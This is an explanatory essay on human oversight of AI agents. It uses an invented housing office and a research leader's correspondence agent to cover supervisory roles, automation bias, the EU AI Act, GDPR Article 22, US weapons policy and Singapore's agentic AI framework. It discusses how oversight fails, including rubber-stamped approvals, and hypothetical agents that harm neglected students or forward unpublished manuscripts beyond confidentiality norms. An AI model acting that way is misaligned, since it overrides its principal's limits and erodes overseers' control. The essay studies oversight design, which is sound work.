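# Human oversight of AI agents in shared decisions: who decides, what supervisors catch, and who settles unclear and ethical questions

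## What it means to supervise an AI agent and what it means to decide

Human oversight of AI agents means keeping control of software that acts for people by watching it, checking and correcting its work, stopping it, and setting the limits within which it runs. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It may search records, run code, send messages or move money, often over many steps. Companies and public bodies now use agents alongside their staff, and a person is usually expected to keep the final say. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this person has to get their own work done through the agent and oversee it at the same time.

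Older software made the second job easier because its designers had fixed what it could do. According to *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), nobody can fully specify an agent's course of action beforehand or fully verify it afterwards. The paper also warns, based on theory rather than measurement, that people and an agent can share an understanding of the task while the people lose any real oversight of it. "The final say" could therefore mean quite different things, which an example helps to distinguish.

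### An invented housing office

In an invented example, two officers, Ruth and Karim, run a city's emergency housing aid. About forty applications arrive each morning, and the fund can pay roughly twelve. Four AI agents do most of the handling. One extracts the facts from the forms and letters, one checks those facts against tenancy and benefit records, one ranks the applications, and one drafts the letters and prepares the payments. A fifth agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among the four and combines their results into an ordered list, with a line of reasons beside each name. The officers have instructed the agents to "put the most vulnerable first". They give instructions in the name of the city, which is the principal, meaning the body the agents act for. The officers and agents form a human-AI team, since neither can finish the morning's work without the other.

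In this office, deciding means setting the aim, weighing the options and choosing among them. Supervising means watching work, approving it, correcting it and stopping it. One person can do both, and usually does in a small office without agents.

Now suppose the ranking agent gives most weight to medical conditions, because a doctor's letter is easy to find in a file. Ruth reads the list. The twelve people at the top are ill and poor, the reasons are accurate, and she signs. At place nineteen is a family sleeping in a car, with no doctor's letter. Had the agent given most weight to nights without a roof, a different twelve would have come up, just as plausible on paper, and Ruth would have signed that list too. Her signature was necessary for the payments, but it did nothing to select one list over the other. She can go on like this for a year, approving every list and deciding very little.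 (Economists would say that she has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and lacks real authority, effective control over what is decided.)

Suppose Karim spends one afternoon writing a rule that households with nowhere to sleep tonight come before everyone else, and then never looks at a list. He has supervised almost nothing, but he has decided more about who gets the money than Ruth has with her two hundred signatures.

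A high approval rate alone is therefore little evidence of careful review. HULA is a coding system in which software engineers must approve a plan before the system writes any code. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, reports that engineers in one deployment approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, but cautions that approval does not establish how carefully anyone reviewed or understood a plan. The engineers could have approved that many because they read carefully and the plans were good, or because they hurried through mediocre ones.

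### Four points at which a person can act

A person can supervise an AI agent before the work starts, during planning, during execution, or after the work is done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies the same four stages from interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents: setting controls in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its output. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains the division, but it is still a convenient way to organize the subject.

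A much older account covers nearly the same ground. In the early 1980s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied people who ran power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles through computers, and compared them to managers who give staff general directions and get summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, set out five functions of such a supervisor:

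- Plan: decide what the computer should control automatically, and when to shut it down.
- Teach: program that plan into the computer. The report's word is "instructing"; Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, uses "teach".
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: break into it to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency.
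- Learn: draw from experience what would make the next plan better.

The functions run at different speeds. A supervisor monitors and adjusts in a fast loop, goes from intervening to giving new instructions more slowly, and uses what they have learned in planning only over long intervals. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, placing planning and teaching before the agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning afterwards.

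Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that supervisory control could never be a completely closed system, because the human must be able to set the subgoals. This doesn't fully apply to AI agents, which set subgoals themselves. When Ruth and Karim's orchestrator proposes how to handle a new kind of application, it has already done much of what Sheridan called planning before either of them sees the proposal. Their part is plan review, which means examining a proposed course before work starts. Whether that counts as deciding depends on whether they change the plan or could change it.

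The other common vocabulary describes where the person stands relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and inspects afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture for the first two with a causal test of whether the process can produce its output without the person. If it cannot, the person is a gate, and in the loop. If it can, but the person is able to change or prevent the output, the person is a switch, and on the loop. The test separates a computer that acts once someone approves from one that acts unless someone objects within a minute, though the two may sit close together on a scale of automation. Baum and Laux classify setting constraints in advance, more commonly called being "over the loop", as an "anticipatory"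 form of being on the loop.

| Point | What the officers can do | Sheridan's functions | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Say what "vulnerable" means, cap payments, list the cases that must come to a person | Plan, teach | Over the loop |
| At the plan | Read and change the proposed steps and ranking criteria | Plan, teach | In the loop, if work waits for their approval |
| During execution | Watch, stop a payment, sign or refuse the list | Monitor, intervene | In the loop where agents wait for a yes; on the loop where they proceed unless stopped |
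| After the work | Read a sample of files, compare paid and refused cases, rewrite the instruction | Learn | Over the loop |

One person can occupy several of these positions at once, each for a different process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver may have set the sensitivity of the emergency braking earlier.

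Ruth is in the loop for payments, because on their definition a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it has become. The office could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it has "a human in the loop". But she is only on the loop for the order of the names, which stands unless she changes it. To change it well, she would have to know the files of the twenty-eight people who missed out.

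Having her approve everything, including each step of the ranking, could cancel out the time the agent saves. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If the leader reviews every item, the agent saves her no time; if she only looks at overall patterns now and then, she will miss what matters to her in particular messages. They conclude that supervisors should shift effort towards instructing the agent beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards, and should state the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person (escalation). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that people cannot approve every action once chains of action grow long. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the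 action is.

When an agent asks for approval matters as much as how often it asks. If it has already taken an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of what agents can and cannot yet do, calls the exchange "notification rather than control". The survey also says that for meaningful oversight, a person needs the evidence, the power to reject or change the plan, a way to pause the work and revoke the agent's access, and a way to return to a safe state. Ruth signs before any money moves, which helps, but the main thing she lacks is the evidence.

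When several agents work together, missing information can be hard to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which agents do not pass on or ask for information that is needed. If the intake agent reads that a family is sleeping in a car and the ranking agent never receives that fact, the finished list will not show it. The Singapore document makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent across the chain of agents. In this example the city would be responsible, and in practice Karim would do the work, provided someone has told him it is his.

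### Three kinds of unclear case

Escalation helps only if the right kind of question reaches the right person. Cases in the housing office can be unclear in at least three ways, and each needs different human input.

An application may leave out the date the landlord will change the locks. This is missing information, and the remedy is to get it from someone who knows, often the applicant or a court clerk, because Ruth's opinion can't supply the date.

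The file may also be complete while the instruction has several readings. "Most vulnerable" could mean most likely to die, closest to sleeping outdoors, or least able to cope without help, and each reading produces a different list. More facts about the applicants won't show which one the principal meant. Daft and Lengel's *A Proposed Integration Among Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Designs* made this distinction for human managers decades ago. People reduce uncertainty by acquiring more data, but they reduce what Daft and Lengel call equivocality by building a shared interpretation. Here, someone entitled to speak for the principal needs to state what it meant.

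Agents can miss both ambiguous instructions and missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes five cases built on verbs such as "finalize", which might mean save or send. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them, though in two cases a model happened to pick a safe reading. In another case, the request for data omitted the year, although records existed for several years. These cases are too few to estimate a rate. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by 17.4 percentage points more where the goal was missing than where it was ambiguous.

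The third kind is a conflict of values. Suppose the officers have the facts and agree that both illness and homelessness make a person vulnerable, but only one grant remains. A man with heart failure lives in a damp flat, and a mother with two children will lose her home on Friday. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) borrows a term for this from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Options are "on a par" when they matter to a comparable degree but neither is better and they aren't equal, and a choice between them is a hard choice. For Chang, as the paper's earlier version (2019) reports, a person resolves a hard choice by putting their own agency behind one option, which creates a new reason for it. If that is right, it matters a good deal who chooses, because more information would not reveal a correct answer. The choice requires a commitment, with reasons,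 from someone who has the standing to make it and can answer for it.

Not everyone accepts that this third kind exists. Epistemicism, as Dobbe and colleagues call it, holds that every such comparison has a correct answer, but we don't know it. If so, the conflict is a lack of information, which an agent might supply by learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues reply that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and sometimes ought not to be observed. They also extend Chang's idea from one chooser to many. They argue that because the people affected differ in interests and power, being represented in the data isn't enough, and they also need a way to dissent from the rule. I find it hard to see how an office could settle the philosophical dispute, but it may not need to.

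 Even if a correct ranking exists, nobody will have it by Friday, and someone must choose and answer for the choice.

One kind can also turn into another. When an agent asks Karim what he meant by "vulnerable", he may realise that he never meant anything so exact. The agent seemed to be asking about his intention, but to answer honestly he has to make a value choice on the spot. The opposite error is probably harder to catch, in which an agent treats a conflict of values as information missing from the form, asks whether the mother has a doctor's letter, and ranks her lower when she does not.

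### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

All of this assumes that a person at one of the four points will use the chance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, produces two sorts of error. Ruth might approve a payment to the first name on the list although a note in the file shows that the applicant has already found a home. Or she might overlook the family in the car because nothing on the list drew her attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues add anchoring, which makes people agree more readily with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own, as Ruth does.

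A related failing is complacency, in which people check a system less carefully because it seems reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Ruth has such a task because she also answers the telephone. Approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention after answering many approval prompts, may weaken checking further.

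A more conscientious officer may not be enough, for the classic reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Writing about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to watch the system and to take over when it fails. Failures tend to demand unusual actions, so the operator then needs more skill than average. But skill fades without use, and automation has removed the daily work that maintained it.

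Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more factors, and does so faster, than the person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail.

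Only some of this seems to apply to Ruth. She does not manually control a plant, and there is no correct list of the "most vulnerable" in the way that there is a correct temperature for a chemical process. Bainbridge's point about superior computers fits the agent that checks tenancy records better than it fits a choice between a sick man and a homeless family, where Ruth's judgement differs from the agent's in more than speed. The point about practice does seem to apply, and Mitchell and colleagues think that emerging evidence supports it for AI agents. Ruth interviewed applicants for ten years before the agents arrived, and she can still sense when a file leaves something out. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An officer who joins next year will have read mostly lists.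 If the agents are good, that officer will rarely see hard cases, and Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

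## Where laws and official rules place the human

Legal texts are good evidence of the role governments want a person to have when a machine helps make a decision, but poor evidence of what the person does in practice. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, its older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US military's directive on autonomous weapons, and Singapore's guidance, which is the only one of the four that deals specifically with AI agents.

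| Text | What it requires of people | Fit with an agent that takes hundreds of small actions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to intervene | Partial: a person can stop the agent, but has no guidance on which actions to look at |
| AI Act, Article 14, extra rule for remote biometric identification | A check by two people | Poor: the rule suits single matches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision where the effect on someone is serious, with exceptions | Fairly good: the rule attaches to the outcome, however many steps led to it |
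| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment over force, plus senior officials' decisions to develop and field a weapon | Poor: it covers weapons, and agents that only plan may fall outside it |
| Singapore's framework | A human check at chosen points, and ability to intervene elsewhere | Good, but voluntary |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses include remote biometric identification, hiring, and deciding who qualifies for essential public assistance, so the duties would probably apply to Ruth and Karim's housing office.

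The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the human oversight provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It can build safeguards into the system, identify steps for the deployer to take, or both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the city. The safeguards must suit the risks, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy.

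The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
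- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Each item is something the human must be able to do. Suppose Ruth's screen explains the ranking, warns her about automation bias, lets her reorder the names and has a stop button. The provider may have done its part, even if she signs two hundred lists without moving a name. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch and not a gate. The item on automation bias requires especially little, since people can know that they tend to over-trust a system and still do it.

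The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This could be the harder requirement for the housing office to meet. Ruth has the authority to refuse a list and ten years' experience of interviewing. It is less clear that a new officer who has only read lists would be competent, or that someone who also answers the telephone has enough support.

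Neither provision specifies who decides what "most vulnerable" means. If an agent misreads an instruction the same way every time, an overseer has no anomaly to detect.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. They check the match, but someone else may decide what to do about the person identified. The double check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because governments would probably buy such a system mainly for those uses.

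Two people can verify a match because it is a single event with a right answer. Baum and colleagues argue that the models of oversight behind Article 14 assume identifiable points at which a person can step in, whereas an agent takes many small actions that may each matter little but together do serious harm. The power to override the system "in any particular situation" is of limited use to Ruth if she cannot tell which of several hundred steps to override. A safe state is also harder to define for an agent than for a machine tool. If she stops the agents after they have sent twelve letters and made five payments, seven households have been promised money that has not arrived.

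Baum and colleagues think a principal could arguably satisfy Article 14 by writing a "normative agenda" that sets out the rules, values and escalation conditions under which the agent must work. Article 14 requires oversight during use, so a document that nobody returned to would probably not be enough, and much of the oversight would have to come from the escalation conditions.

None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to uses like the housing office's from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, changes were needed partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. A system in service before the relevant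 date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, but their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Ruth could therefore sign lists for more than three years before Article 14 applied to her office.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. It lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the bodies that assess whether systems conform to the Act. The code helps determine which body may assess an agent, but it adds no duty to oversee one.

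### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations working out human oversight can look to the GDPR for guidance. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

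The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including health data such as the doctors' letters in Ruth's files.

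Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". If any human act at the end of the process were enough to avoid the rule, an organisation could have someone approve every automated result without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent a lender a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the lender turned her down. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

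The court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant had a poor score. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was produced. SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it to the applicant.

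The judgment implies that when a person merely signs, the law may locate the decision in the automated step before the signature, depending on how heavily the outcome relies on that step. If Ruth pays the first twelve names on the ranking agent's list every morning, the list looks much like SCHUFA's score.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, while Ruth and her agents all work for the city. The court did not rule on cases where the reviewer works within the same organisation, but European data protection authorities had already addressed them in guidelines revised in 2018. According to the authorities, a decision does not become human because a person routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also give denial of a housing benefit as an example of a legal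 effect.

The applicants with the strongest claim under this reasoning may be those Ruth never considers. She at least reads the reasons beside the top twelve names, but nobody opened the file of the family ranked nineteenth. Unless Ruth looked further down the list, the ranking decided that family's application.

Article 22 suits agents better than its age suggests, because it applies to outcomes that matter to someone and so does not require a person to approve each step. By the logic of SCHUFA, an intermediate step can also be the decision if everything after it follows almost automatically. But "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold, so a court would have to examine how the office used the lists. A record of which names Ruth moved, and why, would probably help the city more than two hundred signatures.

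### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Depending on what is appropriate, a person could exercise that judgment by choosing a target or by deciding to launch a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, so this standard does not amount to a requirement that a person approve each shot.

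Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this directive nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The vagueness was deliberate, as the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016, because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). That is fair for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting vehicles, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed level against which to judge whether a commander complied.

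The directive also sets more exact requirements. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This escalation rule holds the weapon to people's intentions as well as to the commands they entered.

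A commander's intentions may not cover what happens after an order is given, though, as an example from Just Security shows. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on the formation. Any agent that works for long without contact can face the same problem, when an order that was clear at the start becomes ambiguous as the situation changes.

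People also make earlier decisions about whole types of weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks so large or fast that people could hardly handle one target at a time.

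The directive is a poor fit for AI agents in general because it covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. An agent that sifts intelligence and proposes courses of action to a commander might influence who dies more than a missile's guidance system does, but according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive would cover such an agent. A commander who always accepted the agent's first proposal would be in much the same position as Ruth.

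The text may soon change, or may have changed already. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The department had 90 days, and the update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis during that period. The memorandum also places accountability for AI use with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

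### Singapore's checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, a problem the older rules leave open. The first version appeared in January 2026. Version 1.5, which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, followed in May, with a further update on 5 June. The framework is not binding, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as guidance that recommends measures to organisations.

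IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve its significant steps, give approval only at critical steps or failures, or only observe, with a possible audit later. At every level, organisations should define checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and atypical behaviour, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits. If the person who should approve is unreachable, the default should be to refuse the action.

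The framework includes a case from the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking. It needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for the session. Permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project, but the system can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. A lasting approval works as a rule for future commands, so the engineer who gives it is in the loop for the first command and over the loop for similar ones that follow, perhaps without noticing the difference.

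IMDA also recommends that organisations monitor human oversight by tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate fatigue or automation bias. These are sensible warning signs, but a low override rate, like the high approval rate for HULA's plans, could also mean that the agent performs well. To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to know how many errors there were to catch.

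Where the checkpoint goes matters as much as whether there is one. Payments are irreversible, so an office that followed IMDA's list might put its checkpoint where Ruth already signs, after the ranking has already influenced the decision. X0PA, a recruitment company in another of the framework's cases, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection. This at least lets a recruiter question who is shortlisted, although the recruiter still sees the agent's scores and reasons.

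IMDA goes further than the European texts on unclear instructions. Its sample controls include prompting an agent to summarise its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it proceeds. It also suggests that an organisation's leaders set the high-level goals and the escalation processes. In the housing office, the city's leadership would then consider what "most vulnerable" means before Ruth had to.

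### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these texts assume that a suitable person in the right place can make a difference. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government, and argued that the assumption is mostly wrong. Some of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". On Green's reading of the research, people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches expects of them. They often follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often do so for poor reasons. (The field data on officials, which a later section covers, bear on this.)

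Green also argues that the policies do harm even where nobody relies on the overseer to catch much. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or contested algorithm, because the agency can point to the human safeguard. The city can tell an angry applicant that an officer reviewed the list, and if a newspaper finds the family in the car, Ruth is the officer whose name is on the list. The vendor and the managers who chose the system are less exposed to blame, though they had more control over how it works.

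Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that people can perform any oversight it plans to rely on. The public would then have a democratic opportunity to review the justification and approve or reject it.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it places duties on others as well as on Ruth. Article 14 binds the provider who designs the system, and Article 26 binds the city that deploys it. Article 14 also presents oversight as something of a backstop, aimed in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are applied. So a provider could not excuse a badly built ranking agent by pointing to the officer who signs.

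This answers the criticism about blame better than the criticism about evidence. The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but Article 14 sets no test of this, such as the share of planted errors that an officer must find. A strict regulator might still read "effectively" as requiring proof. The 2026 amendment provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply these articles, and those guidelines could include a test.

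Directive 3000.09 is in one respect closer to Green's proposal, since senior officials must approve a weapon before anyone builds or fields it, in a process that includes realistic testing. But they decide inside the department, and the public has no vote. For the housing office, Green's approach would mean testing, before the first real list, whether officers notice a family like the one at place nineteen, and publishing the result before the city decided whether to use the agents.

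## Philosophical accounts of human control and responsibility

Lawmakers have mostly left open how much control a person needs to count as being in charge, and philosophers have tried to supply a standard. Their arguments can show what a standard implies and where it conflicts with another, but not how often real supervisors meet it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), and a year later it was a central theme of United Nations talks. It still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of writing on health care, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential, although 17 of the records mentioned a condition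 called "tracing" and 12 mentioned "tracking".

Both come from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which argues that being in the loop is not enough for control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence what matters.

They adapt an idea from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people control an action, in the sense that makes them responsible for it, when it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. This requires no special power to escape cause and effect, so a person who hands a decision to a machine does not lose responsibility merely by doing so. For a machine to remain under meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary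 conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: someone can always trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. As Baum and colleagues put it, that person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

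A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The ranking agent relied on doctors' letters only because they are easy to find, so Ruth's list would have been the same if the city had cared more about homelessness than about illness. The list therefore does not track the city's reasons, even on mornings when it happens to be good. Karim's rule about households with nowhere to sleep passes this test, since he could reverse the rule and the list would change.

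Tracing is harder to establish for Karim. He never looks at a list, so he may not know how the agents apply his rule. They might, for example, count a friend's sofa as somewhere to sleep. Ruth sees every list but doesn't know why illness dominates it. Tracing requires one person with the relevant understanding, and it is doubtful that two people who each have part of it meet that requirement.

Tracking also doesn't specify which reasons a system must respond to. In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted reasons by their distance from the action, calling the near ones proximal and the remote ones distal. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* orders them from proximal to distal as intentions, plans, norms and values. A self-driving car can respond to every proximal reason to brake, merge or yield and still fail to track the driver's plan to get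 home safely rather than quickly.

### What the supervisor needs

Meaningful human control is a test of a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask the narrower question of what the overseer needs. They hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan, Uth and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain roughly as follows:

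- Causal power: the overseer can influence the system in ways that matter to their goals.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, the system, the possible interventions and their consequences.
- Self-control: the overseer acts autonomously and keeps their attention on the job.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants the oversight to work.

Ruth has causal power, because she can reorder the list or refuse it, and nobody doubts her intentions. The telephone strains her self-control. She clearly lacks epistemic access to the twenty-eight files she never opens, and since every condition is necessary, giving her more power to stop the system would not make up for that. Sterz and colleagues allow, however, that some jobs need less knowledge or less power than others.

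These conditions matter for blame as well as for catching errors. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from what they were responsible for. An office that wants its overseers to feel responsible should probably give them a meaningful choice, beyond signing off on decisions.

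### The secretary agent and the neglected students

Baum and colleagues think that even a well-placed supervisor faces a difficulty if she only reacts to what an agent does. Suppose the research leader in their example had time to approve everything her agent does with her correspondence. In one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar sender or a peripheral topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators, so the refusals fall disproportionately on students. She would probably have approved each refusal, because the wrong lies in their combined effect and isn't visible in any one of them.

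A review at the end of the week would show the pattern, but by then the students would have gone without supervision. In another of the paper's examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it and has good reason to read it, then does the same for several others. After half a dozen such messages, the work is circulating more widely than the research leader's norm of confidentiality allows, and a later review couldn't undo this because she can't recall the copies.

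More frequent reviews would partly answer the objection to reviewing patterns. If she looked every evening instead of every Friday, a student would lose little by waiting a day. The objection is stronger for the manuscripts, where a few small steps do irreversible harm. Baum and colleagues also make a point that more frequent reviews would not address. She needs a standard to see anything wrong in a week of refusals, and the agent needed the same standard on Monday. A human secretary would have learned it from working in the group, or would have asked. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no such tacit knowledge of the organisation, so the principal must write down the distal reasons beforehand.

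This may overstate the agent's ignorance. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can presumably infer that professors owe students some time, but it is less likely to predict how this professor would rank a thesis draft against a journalist's deadline.

The written result is their normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, here filled in for the research leader:

- Purposes: keep up her correspondence and protect her working time, with an order of priority for when the two conflict.
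- Authorisation boundaries: the agent may decline unsolicited media requests, but may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations: mentoring, confidentiality and the group's standing, which the agent must weigh where the rules don't settle a case.
- Escalation triggers: uncertainty, novelty, high stakes or a drift across many actions.

The agenda then goes through a repeating cycle. She writes it (specification), the agent works within it (runtime), and she reads what happened against it and revises it (inspection). This happens over different timescales. The agent may flag an action during a session, she may read the log at the end of a day and look for patterns every few months, and a change in her job calls for a broader rewrite. She can also learn from inspection what she already cared about. She had never written that supervision comes first, and realizes she thinks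 so when she sees who was refused. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose because she had given no ranking, and inspection gives the students a chance to object.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can fail. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader never writes that supervision matters | The research leader |
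| Translation | She writes it, but the system reduces it to a search for the word "thesis" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction in usable form and still declines the students | The provider |
| Inspection | The log shows the pattern and nobody notices | The research leader if she was careless; the provider if no person could have read the log |

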